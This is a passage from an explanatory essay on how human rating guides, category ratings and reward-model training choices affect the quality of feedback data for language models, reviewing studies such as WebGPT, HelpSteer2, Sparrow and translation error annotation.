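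The distinction doesn't determine how long a prescriptive guide should be. Röttger and colleagues compared detailed guidelines with almost none, so their results are little help in deciding whether to add a 100th page to a 99-page guide. They also acknowledge that no guide can settle every case and that raters need time to refer back to it. Their experiment measured agreement, so we can't tell from it how often the raters applied the guidelines as the researchers intended.

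### A five-page guide for legal documents

Lawsuits can be used to check this, because one person has the authority to decide the right label. When a company has to hand over documents, a senior lawyer decides which ones count as relevant. Junior reviewers apply that decision to the rest, so a reviewer who disagrees with the senior lawyer has made an error.

In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012) had two raters judge documents from a research exercise. The raters judged some documents using a general description of the topic and others using detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines did not significantly increase agreement between the raters, or between the raters and the official labels.

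Webber's talk *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (2012) describes the experiment's set-up. The general description was a single sentence that covered anything about the alteration, destruction, retention or shredding of documents. The detailed guidelines were five pages long, with numbered criteria and sample sentences from relevant documents. A lawyer wrote them after working with teams on the same topic for dozens of hours. The raters were two final-year high school students on an internship. They probably also co-wrote the paper, since their first names match those of Webber's co-authors.

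The students judged about 234 documents under each set of instructions. Half of the documents were relevant, and most were difficult cases where someone had appealed the original label. The table shows the kappas from the talk.

| Comparison | One-sentence description | Five-page guide |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 0.519 | 0.528 |
| First student with the official labels | 0.454 | 0.555 |
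| Second student with the official labels | 0.710 | 0.637 |

With the longer guide, one student agreed more with the lawyer and the other agreed less, but neither change was significant. An earlier trial on a different topic, with about 80 documents per condition, also found no significant benefit.

The experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Webber calculated that he needed 215 documents per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in kappa of 0.23, a large gain. The first student's rise of 0.10 might be real. Webber cautions that the result may not hold for other topics, instructions or raters.

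Talking to each other changed the students' labels more than the guide did. When they reviewed batches of documents together at the end, their agreement with each other rose to at least 0.95. The first student's agreement with the official labels rose significantly, to about 0.67, while the second student's barely changed. Webber suspects that the first student may simply have adopted the second one's idea of relevance. The labels improved because the second student was nearer to the lawyer's view, but the same process could spread a mistake.

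Webber offers two possible reasons why the guide did not help more. The lawyer may have been unable to put the idea of relevance into writing, or the students may have been unable to keep so many instructions in mind. His experiment can't distinguish between them. A separate test of what the students remembered would have helped show whether they had forgotten the rules or remembered them and still applied them differently.

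The contrast with the hate speech experiment probably also has a simpler explanation, which is that detail seems likely to help most when raters start with different ideas of what the question means. "Hate speech" means different things to different people, and raters with only a short definition reached a kappa of 0.15. The one-sentence legal description already listed the activities that counted, and students using it reached 0.52. Once raters share a basic understanding of the question, their remaining disagreements may depend more on the documents themselves, and another page of general rules may not resolve them.

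### Longer text and example images

Rädsch and colleagues tested more detailed instructions on a much larger scale. They asked 864 people to outline medical instruments in images from surgery: 156 workers at four professional labeling companies and 708 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions: a minimal text, an extended text with fuller descriptions, counterexamples and unusual cases, and the extended text with pictures. The participants labeled 14,040 images, including 4,680 with the extended text without pictures.

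The images had high-quality reference outlines, so Rädsch and colleagues could measure accuracy directly. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Identical outlines score 1. A score of 0 means the rater's outline missed the instrument completely, which they counted as a severe error.

Extending the text had no significant effect on the labels. Across the four companies and Mechanical Turk, the number of severe errors rose by a median of 0.4%, with individual results ranging from a 31.7% fall to a 14.8% rise. The median Dice score did not improve either. The professional raters had expected comprehensive descriptions to improve their work, so a rater's wish for more explanation is weak evidence that it will improve the labels.

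Adding pictures to the extended text reduced severe errors for all five groups, by between 13.6% and 52.3%. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text, which would lower an error rate of 10% to about 4%. The improvement came mainly from difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. The pictures did not significantly improve the outlines raters drew around instruments they had found.

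Rädsch and colleagues tested pictures only with the extended text, so they could not tell whether pictures with the minimal text would have worked just as well and saved raters a lot of reading. The pictures also changed the medium, not just the amount of detail. Most people will recognise a half-hidden surgical instrument more easily from a photograph than from a paragraph. A guide for judging text has no exact equivalent to these pictures, although a sample answer with its correct rating comes close.

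The choice of rater mattered more than the choice of instructions. Under the same conditions, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 91% lower than a Mechanical Turk worker's. The professionals worked longer hours at labeling and relied on it for their main income, so the gap may reflect practice or motivation as well as skill.

### Instructions and examples for judging text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller benefit from sample texts. Crowdworkers read stories, news articles and recipes and decided whether a person or GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had written each one. Without training, they were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They focused mainly on spelling, grammar and style, although GPT-3 was already good at all three.

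The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new crowdworkers, each of whom judged five texts. One group read extended instructions, with advice to look for repetition and factual errors and a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Another group did three practice rounds and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each. The third group did similar practice but compared a human text with a machine text that began with the same prompt.

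| Training | Accuracy | Payment for the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Extended instructions | 52% | $1.25 |
| Practice examples | 55% | $1.75 |
| Practice comparisons | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice examples produced a significant improvement overall, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes alone. The gain of five percentage points was also small for the extra work involved. The examples did change what raters paid attention to. In samples of 150 explanations, the share of remarks about a text's content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about its form fell from 47% to 33%.

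The examples also made raters more confident than their results justified. After practice, they chose "definitely human" or "definitely machine" about 65% of the time, up from about 50%, but they were still wrong on 45% of the texts. If a developer gives more weight to confident ratings, this kind of training could make the data worse.

Clark and colleagues combined examples with practice and feedback, so their experiment doesn't show which of these helped. Someone who only reads the examples in a 170-page guide gets neither practice nor feedback. The task also differed from judging chatbot answers, because people who do that normally know that a machine wrote them. But both tasks require raters to look past fluent wording, and written advice to do so had little effect in the experiment.

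Agreement was an unreliable guide to accuracy here too. Raters who read the extended instructions before judging stories had the highest agreement in the experiment, with an alpha of 0.11 compared with 0.03 for untrained raters, but their accuracy was still only 50%.

### Clear instructions and short ones

Adding a sentence that solves a specific problem may help more than adding detail in general. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) tested eight versions of the instructions for one Mechanical Turk task. Workers had to extract information from a picture and enter it in a set format, which included shortening a web link. The control version ignored seven common pieces of advice about writing instructions, such as using bullet points and giving examples. Each of the other versions followed one piece of that advice. Fifteen people completed each version.

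None of the seven versions was significantly more or less accurate than the control. With only 15 people per version, a difference had to reach 32 percentage points to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed useful improvements. Some of the seven differed significantly from one another. People who were told which tool to use scored 50 points higher than people whose version only made each question answerable on its own, and people who saw examples scored 40 points higher than that group. Wu and Quinn explain that many workers forgot to shorten the link, and that the tools and the examples both related to this step.

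The version that explained when the employer would accept or reject the work was by far the longest, at 199 words compared with an average of about 91. It was also the only one with a significant effect on uptake (the share of people who took the task after seeing it), which was 45 percentage points lower than for the control. Wu and Quinn suggest that the length put people off, and Aroyo and Welty argue that crowdworkers won't read long guides. But the extra words were about rejected work, which workers don't get paid for, and that could have discouraged people even in a shorter version.

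Elangovan and colleagues credited Wu and Quinn with showing that simple words and a logical order can improve instructions. The evidence comes from a separate part of the research, in which 167 workers rated screenshots of 135 real tasks. Workers expected to enjoy a task more, and to do it more accurately, if they found its vocabulary simple and its order logical. They did not do the tasks, so the results don't measure the quality of their work.

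The workers also found most of the real tasks clear, with an average score of 4.1 out of 5. Wu and Quinn had expected lower scores. They suspect that employers who write confusing instructions get poor results and leave the website. Another possibility is that workers only discover what is missing from instructions when they try to follow them.

### Patterns that examples plant in the data

People can pick up unintended patterns from the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples followed the same word pattern, as did about 61% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote.

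In one set of questions about how long events last, all three examples shown to the writers began with "how long". Nearly 88% of the resulting test questions used the same wording, though they could have used "for how much time" or "what is the duration". In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a text refers to, about 36% of the examples asked for somebody's name in a particular way, and almost 60% of the questions crowdworkers wrote did the same.

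People might have used these patterns anyway. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language technology to write five questions for each of two tasks, either with or without examples.

| Task | Usual pattern, without examples | Usual pattern, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| How long events last | 38% | 68% |
| Who or what a text refers to | 8% | 32% |

The examples also reduced variety. In the first task, students used ten different patterns without examples and four with them. In the second, they used nine without examples and five with them. The sample is small, but the effect is large and matches what was found in the 14 datasets.

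These habits affect models trained on the data. In seven of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained smaller models only on questions that followed the usual pattern. The models scored an average of 55.9 on new questions that followed the pattern but 42.2 on those that didn't. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to about four points, and larger models were less sensitive to the patterns. A developer who tests a model on questions with the same pattern as its training data could therefore overestimate how well it performs.

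The participants in this research wrote questions and did not rate answers, so the results apply most directly to raters who write model answers, as some of OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. Something similar could happen with ratings. If every bad answer in a guide is also long, raters may penalise length even when the guide never asks them to. Nobody would notice this from agreement scores, since all the raters would have learned from the same examples.

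Removing the examples would give up the benefits that Rädsch and colleagues found. Parmar and colleagues instead recommend varied examples, and suggest showing each person a different random selection from a growing pool. A varied set for a rating guide might include a long answer that deserves a high score and a short one that deserves a low score. Adding more examples may not be enough, because the datasets in which crowdworkers exaggerated the pattern tended to have more examples in their instructions than average.

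### Questions written for one item

A developer can also put the detail in the questions raters answer instead of in the guide. For the Denver item, a checklist might include the questions "Does the answer give a temperature of about 95 °C?" and "Is the answer one sentence long?" A rater could answer both without looking up the boiling point or remembering how the guide defines Partially Truthful.

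A yes-or-no format is not enough by itself. All the raters in the hate speech experiment answered a yes-or-no question, yet kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.78. Raters must still make a difficult judgement to answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", whereas "Is the answer one sentence long?" requires almost no judgement.

Checklists of this kind and long general guides both replace some of the rater's judgement with decisions made in advance. A rater with a general guide must find the relevant decision among many and work out how it applies, but when a question is written for one item, whoever wrote the question has already done this work. Webber's five-page guide was only partly like a checklist, because it covered a single topic but the students still had to match each document to its criteria.

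An error in the checklist would mislead every rater who followed it, and agreement scores would not reveal the problem. A checklist can also miss faults its author did not expect, such as an answer that gives the correct temperature but adds an insult. The developer would still need an overall judgement or an open comment box to catch these.

### What agreement rates from different projects can't show

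None of these experiments compared a long guide with a short one for rating chatbot answers. Their results don't support the idea that more text reliably improves labels, but they don't show that it makes them worse. In the experiments by Webber, Rädsch and Wu, extra text had no significant effect on accuracy or agreement compared with the shortest or plainest version. Webber's detailed guide was five pages long, so his result may not apply to a 170-page guide.

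Comparing AI developers that use guides of different lengths would not fill this gap, because their raters, prompts and answers would also differ. OpenAI reported agreement of about 73% for InstructGPT. If a developer with a shorter guide reported a higher or lower figure, any of these other differences could explain it.

The choice of answers alone can have a large effect. Suppose raters agree on 90% of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and 60% of pairs in which the answers are close. If four-fifths of a project's pairs have a clear winner, overall agreement will be

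0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

If only one-fifth of the pairs have a clear winner, agreement will be 66%, even with the same raters and guide. Agreement can therefore fall as a developer's models improve, because raters see fewer pairs with an obviously bad answer.

A fair test would randomly assign raters to a short guide, a long guide or a short guide with examples, and have them all judge the same answers, including some with known labels. It would also record how long the raters took. It should report results for ordinary and unusual answers separately. Much of a long guide deals with unusual cases, so an average over mostly ordinary answers could make those pages seem useless even if they prevented serious mistakes on the unusual ones.

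*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that language models labeled text substantially better with the original guide for human raters than with a minimal prompt, on every dataset and with every model tested. A model can process the whole guide again for each item, while a person has to remember it or look things up. The details in a guide may therefore be useful even when human raters get little benefit from them, though these labeling tasks were different from judging which of two chatbot answers is better.

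## What is done with the category ratings

Raters spend time on every category on a rating form, whether or not the developer uses the ratings. Some developers train only on the overall judgement, while others make each category a separate part of the reward.

### From a preference to a reward

The formula that OpenAI used to turn InstructGPT's reward scores into probabilities is called the Bradley–Terry model. To train a reward model with it, developers calculate a loss for every comparison, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice:

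loss = ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and rises to 1.31 if it trails by one. Training lowers the average loss, so a rater who clicks on the wrong answer pushes the worse answer's score up relative to the better one's.

This basic version ignores how strongly the rater preferred the answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They tested the result on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. The overall score, an average over four kinds of task, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Raters need no extra entry to record the strength of a preference, so this improvement adds little to their work.

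Category ratings play no part in either version. They can affect the reward only by influencing which answer the rater chooses.

### Weighted sums and gates

To use the categories directly, a developer has to combine them into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which s is the score in a category and w is its weight:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The alternative is a gate, which rejects any answer that fails a particular category, however well it does on the others. Apple's priority rule for truthful and safe answers works much like a gate.

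The two methods can rank the Denver answers differently. Suppose the top rating in a category is worth 2 points, the middle one 1 and the bottom one 0, and all the weights are 1. Suppose a strict rater marks answer B's second sentence as Not Following. Both answers have the same ratings for language and harmfulness, so we can leave those out.

| Category | Answer A (short, false) | Answer B (longer, true) |
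|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 | 0 |
| Concision | 2 | 1 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 3 |
| With a gate on truthfulness | Rejected | 3 |

The weighted sum gives the false answer the higher score. If the rater had been more lenient and chosen Partially Following, the answers would have tied at 4. Raising the weight of truthfulness above 1.5 would put answer B ahead here, but on a form with more categories, a false answer could still earn enough points elsewhere to win.

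A gate prevents this, but it makes one rating decisive. If the rater doesn't notice the false temperature, answer A passes with 6 points. If the rater wrongly marks answer B as false, the gate rejects a good answer. A gate also doesn't train the model to favor a nearly correct answer over an absurd one, because it rejects both.

Nvidia used a weighted sum for some of its training with *HelpSteer2*:

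reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench's prompts. Raters also scored complexity and verbosity, but the sum did not include those scores.

### What WebGPT asked and what it used

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI project, asked raters for far more information than it used. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, and collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

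Under the full procedure, raters first flagged questions that made no sense. They then read one answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were, and marked how well each claim was supported and whether it was relevant. After doing the same for the other answer, they compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, coherence and the usefulness of the supported information. Finally, they decided which answer was more useful overall.

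A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, if a tie against a preference counts as half an agreement.

Nakano and colleagues used only the final rating for training, and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the raters' other answers, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in 10% of comparisons and could skip everything except the final rating in the rest.

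The unused questions may still have been worthwhile if they made raters think more carefully. A rater who has to check every claim against its source is more likely to notice an invented fact before giving a verdict. Nakano and colleagues designed the procedure partly for this reason, to make comparisons less ambiguous and so reduce label noise. They also argue that detailed instructions produce more consistent comparisons than minimal ones. But they did not test this directly, because they used the minimal instructions with new raters and a different set of answers, from Reddit.

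Other evidence suggests that extra questions can distract raters as well as focus them. The paramedic examiners who scored seven categories noticed fewer relevant actions than those who scored two. I expect a question about whether a source supports a claim to help more than a question about coherence, because a rater can judge coherence while reading but has to check a source separately. The researchers could have used WebGPT's mix of compulsory and optional steps to test this by randomly assigning comparisons to the two groups and measuring agreement in each.

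The WebGPT results give a rough idea of the cost of the intermediate questions. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. If dropping the questions had halved the time per comparison, OpenAI could have collected twice as many for the same money. The questions would then have been worth keeping only if they improved the labels enough to raise accuracy by more than about 1.8%. That is a fairly small gain, but nobody measured whether the questions produced it.

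### Five scores or one

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 reward model learns from the category ratings by predicting a separate score on each of the dataset's five scales, rather than one score. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the raters' score, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one point.

*HelpSteer2* gives two main arguments for this design. First, longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained only on preferences may learn to reward length. A model that has to predict verbosity separately should more easily distinguish helpfulness from length. Second, scores on a fixed scale mean the same thing for every prompt. A Bradley–Terry model learns only differences between answers to the same prompt, so an answer it scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer it scores 2 on another.

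A model based on Llama 3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, scored 88.8 on RewardBench after this training. The same base model scored 73.9 when trained on HH-RLHF, a set of preference comparisons from Anthropic, and 66.1 when trained on the original HelpSteer data. The original data had the same five categories, so the categories alone can't explain the high score. The two HelpSteer datasets differed in their raters, filtering, prompts and answers, any of which could have contributed.

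*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers a fairer test of the categories, because its researchers trained models on the same answers with different sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five category scores | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness score only | 93.0 |
| Preferences and their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness first, then preferences and their strength | 93.7 |

Adding the other four categories to helpfulness did not raise the overall score, which is unsurprising because correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated in the data. The 0.6-point difference is small and could easily be noise. The model using all five scores did better at telling a good answer from a great one (85.5 against 84.2), the task closest to HelpSteer2's purpose, but slightly worse on the other three kinds of task.

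Preferences added more to the helpfulness score than the other categories did. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences. A later adjustment to the combined model brought its score to 94.1.

Written justifications helped less. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write out a comparison before choosing an answer, using the raters' explanations as examples. These models scored 88.1, while similar models trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations, and that more structured ones might work better.

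These results don't show that Nvidia could have removed the other questions from the form. The raters who gave the helpfulness scores had also scored the other four categories and written justifications, which may have improved their judgement. To find out, Nvidia would have needed a second group of raters who scored helpfulness alone.

The separate scores also have uses that RewardBench doesn't measure. Nvidia trained some language models to produce answers with requested scores, then asked them for moderate complexity and verbosity (2 out of 4) and top scores for the other three qualities. A developer can't set these levels separately with a single preference score.

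### Rewards for particular errors

Raters can also use categories to mark exactly where an answer goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), raters checked answers based on supplied passages. They highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support. They also noted missing information.

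The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the three types of error. The relevance model scored each part of a sentence, the factual model scored each sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. The researchers then added the scores together, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. A false sentence lowered the language model's reward at that sentence, not just at the end of the answer.

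Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as giving preferences. But raters who marked errors read and rewrote only one answer, while those who gave preferences compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Raters agreed more on each type of error than on the preferences, although they often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended.

The error labels also seem to have been easier to learn from. The completeness model correctly predicted which of two answers had less missing information 70.9% of the time. The preference model predicted the overall preference only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of this gap may arise because an overall preference depends partly on taste.

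Wu and colleagues then trained one language model on the three separate rewards and another on preferences. In a human evaluation of 200 test questions, the model with separate rewards made fewer errors of relevance and of fact. Its answers were more complete on 39 questions and less complete on 19. Raters preferred its answers overall on 61 questions and the other model's on 49, with ties on the rest. A gap this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if the models were equally good. The evidence that the model made fewer errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that people preferred its answers.

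Some of the benefit may come from knowing where an error is rather than from having several categories. In a separate experiment with a single category, toxicity, the researchers used an automatic scorer either after each sentence or once at the end. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.130 with one score at the end and 0.081 with a score after each sentence. A long form like Apple's, which collects six ratings of a whole answer, would not show where the errors are.

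Separate rewards can also conflict, so two developers with identical ratings could end up with very different chatbots if they weight the rewards differently. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight for relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer length fell from about 110 to 75 and the factual score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. A model trained without the relevance reward copied long stretches of the passages, while one trained without the factual reward made up more.

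### When a slower form pays for itself

Instead of having one rater fill in a long form, a developer can pay several raters for a quick verdict. Suppose that a quick rating of which answer is better is right 75% of the time, and that three raters make their mistakes independently. The chance that a majority is right is

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

A form that takes three times as long is a better use of the money only if a single rater using it is right more than 84% of the time, which is how often a majority of three quick raters would be right. If the form takes five times as long, the single rater has to be right more often than a majority of five quick raters, who would be right about 90% of the time.

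Long forms don't always take three times as long as a single comparison, however, because raters have to read the answers either way. By the earlier estimate for Apple's form, a rater would need about 7.5 minutes for all 14 judgements and about 5.4 minutes for the final comparison alone, so three raters making only that comparison would need about 16 minutes in total. Category ratings can therefore take less time than another rater's opinion when most of the time goes on reading. They take much longer when each one requires its own research, as WebGPT's ratings of sources and claims did.

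The majority-vote calculation also overstates the value of extra raters if they share a misunderstanding. Suppose an unclear rule misleads all of them on 20% of items, and each is right 93.75% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 75% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.9375), but a majority of three is right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%. A longer form that clarified the rule could raise that limit.

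Language models are an extreme example of shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between sentences, using datasets with 100 human labels per item. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Human raters may err in more varied ways, so the same ratio may not apply to them, but raters who learn from the same guide and examples are not fully independent either.

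### More items or more raters

A quick form lets a developer collect more ratings, which can be used to get more raters for each item or to cover more items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined this choice for tests that compare two models. The researchers built a simulator based on the patterns of human ratings in five datasets. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one deliberately worse, and looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect the difference reliably.

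The models were scored in several ways. Accuracy is how often a model's label matches the raters' most common one. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of labels is from the raters', so it distinguishes a comment that 60% of raters call toxic from one that 90% call toxic.

| Dataset | Smallest budget for accuracy | Smallest budget for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
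| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive language across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Posts about work, 5 labels | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Posts about work, 12 labels | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

When models were compared by accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. More ratings per item make the most common label clearer, but they leave fewer items on which to compare the models. With 2,500 ratings of toxic comments and a smaller gap between the models, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating per item, but in only 65% with ten.

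Using many more raters worked better under total variation, and Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding raters is often more effective than adding items. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* goes further and states that each example needs at least ten raters, but this doesn't hold for most of the accuracy results.

Some of the recommended splits would also be impractical. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per item, a test would contain only about eight items, far too few to represent what people ask a chatbot. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence intervals, the best number of raters per item for total variation was between one and eight on all five datasets. They say they could not afford to collect new ratings to check their simulations.

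Other studies also disagree about whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that up to 100 ratings per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when raters scored twice as many documents once each than when two raters scored each document. I find the case for more items stronger if a developer mainly wants to know which chatbot is better, but a developer who wants to know how opinion is divided needs more raters per item.

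The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. Five contractors provided about half of WebGPT's data, so their habits could have affected thousands of comparisons. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items makes apparent differences between models less significant, and that developers need larger budgets to compensate.

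## Asking each rater for less

A developer can keep a detailed guide and still shorten each rater's task by assigning only part of the work. A rater might apply one rule instead of all of them, judge one clause instead of a whole answer, or mark an error without saying what kind it is. Some of these methods also shorten the whole project, while others lengthen it.

### One rule at a time

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others.

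Raters did two main jobs. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies. In the second, they saw just one of the 23 rules, such as the one about financial advice, and could ignore the rest. They talked to the chatbot, trying to make it break that rule, and then rated whether it had on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

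DeepMind trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the preferences and a separate rule reward model on the judgements about rules. The rule reward model took a conversation and the text of one rule and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken it. Because the rule was part of the input, one model could handle all 23 rules. Sparrow's reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, minus penalties for length and bad formatting.

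Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule reported success in 8% of conversations. The rule scores seem to have helped, because a version trained only on preferences broke rules more often than the same language model given only written instructions. But Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect a lack of data was one reason. They had limited the work on upsetting subjects to protect raters, and collected 515 ratings on microaggressions compared with 4,302 on claims to have feelings or opinions.

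They also compared specific rules with a general one, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Raters held 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot, about half aimed at one specific rule and half at the general rule. Other raters then judged the conversations. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Some of this difference may come from pooling, since each rater judged at most five rules per conversation and the combined label for the specific rules probably drew on several people.

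A reward model that received the text of each rule also did better than one that only learned whether a conversation had broken any rule. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other model. Both learned from the same labels, so the experiment shows a benefit from recording which rule was broken, although the models' different designs could explain part of the gap.

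Raters given a specific rule can miss problems that no rule covers. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general harm rule revealed harms outside DeepMind's list. A developer can therefore use a general question to discover new rules, even if such a question is a poor way to collect labels.

### Fewer distinctions

Translation researchers have tested having raters mark errors without categorizing them. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater highlights each error in a translation, assigns it a category such as terminology or style, and marks how serious it is. A formula then subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method (ESA), in which raters highlight errors as major or minor but skip the category. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their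 markings still on the screen.

The researchers compared the two methods on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one person. Ten raters with MQM experience used MQM, and two groups of bilingual speakers and translators used ESA. The standard for comparison was a set of MQM ratings that a separate, carefully checked project had already collected for the same translations.

| Measure | ESA | MQM |
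|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage, all raters pooled | 29 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Average of the raters' own median times | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Pairs of translators ranked in the same order as the standard | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Same rater two months later, correlation of scores | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same rater two months later, correlation of rank order | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Damaged passage scored lower than the original | 86% | 78% |
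| Planted error highlighted | 56% | 76% |

ESA took roughly a quarter to a third less time than MQM and ranked the translators equally well. The MQM raters also earned twice the hourly wage, so if time is measured by the raters' own medians, an ESA rating cost about 35% as much as an MQM rating (34/49 × 1/2).

The results on agreement are less clear. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA raters were more consistent, but the rank-order correlation for repeated ratings was higher for MQM. Agreement between different raters was higher with ESA than with MQM (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.28), but the two ESA groups used the same interface and saw the translations in the same order, whereas the two MQM groups did not.

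Asking raters for less loses information about error types, which a developer might need to fix a system. But this information may not have been very reliable. When MQM raters repeated their work after two months, they marked an overlapping error 29.3% of the time and gave it the same severity and category only 11.6% of the time. ESA raters were also less likely to highlight a planted error, although they usually lowered the score. ESA is therefore better suited to ranking systems than to listing all their mistakes.

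Both methods remain in use. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators used ESA for the 2024 round of the annual translation competition WMT, which involved nearly 50,000 translated passages. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses an MQM-based scheme to study errors in translated tests for language models.

Developers can also use a scale with fewer points or drop questions that raters can't answer reliably. For *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers score short news summaries. Scores varied more between raters on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, so the researchers used three points. They also dropped questions about focus, coherence and unclear references because raters could not reliably identify problems of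 these kinds in such short texts.

### Smaller units and samples

A rater who gives a long answer one score for accuracy has to decide how much each error matters. Deciding whether a single clause is true is easier. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, raters scored how faithful a whole summary was to its source. In the other, they judged whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

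Judging clauses brought the raters' scores closer together. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the main set of biomedical summaries. Both approaches ranked the systems in the same order.

A smaller spread could just mean that the clause scores covered less of the scale. But the clause scores also gave more precise estimates of how well automatic measures correlated with human judgement, and that correlation does not depend on how much of the scale raters use. The comparison is weaker for stories than for biomedical articles, because the whole-summary scores for stories came from an earlier project with different raters.

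Raters don't have to judge every clause of a summary. Krishna and colleagues simulated a lighter workload by keeping a random half of each rater's judgements. The summaries ranked in much the same order as with the full set, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. However, the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. For biomedical summaries, raters' scores varied more with 30% or fewer of the clauses than when raters gave each whole summary a single score.

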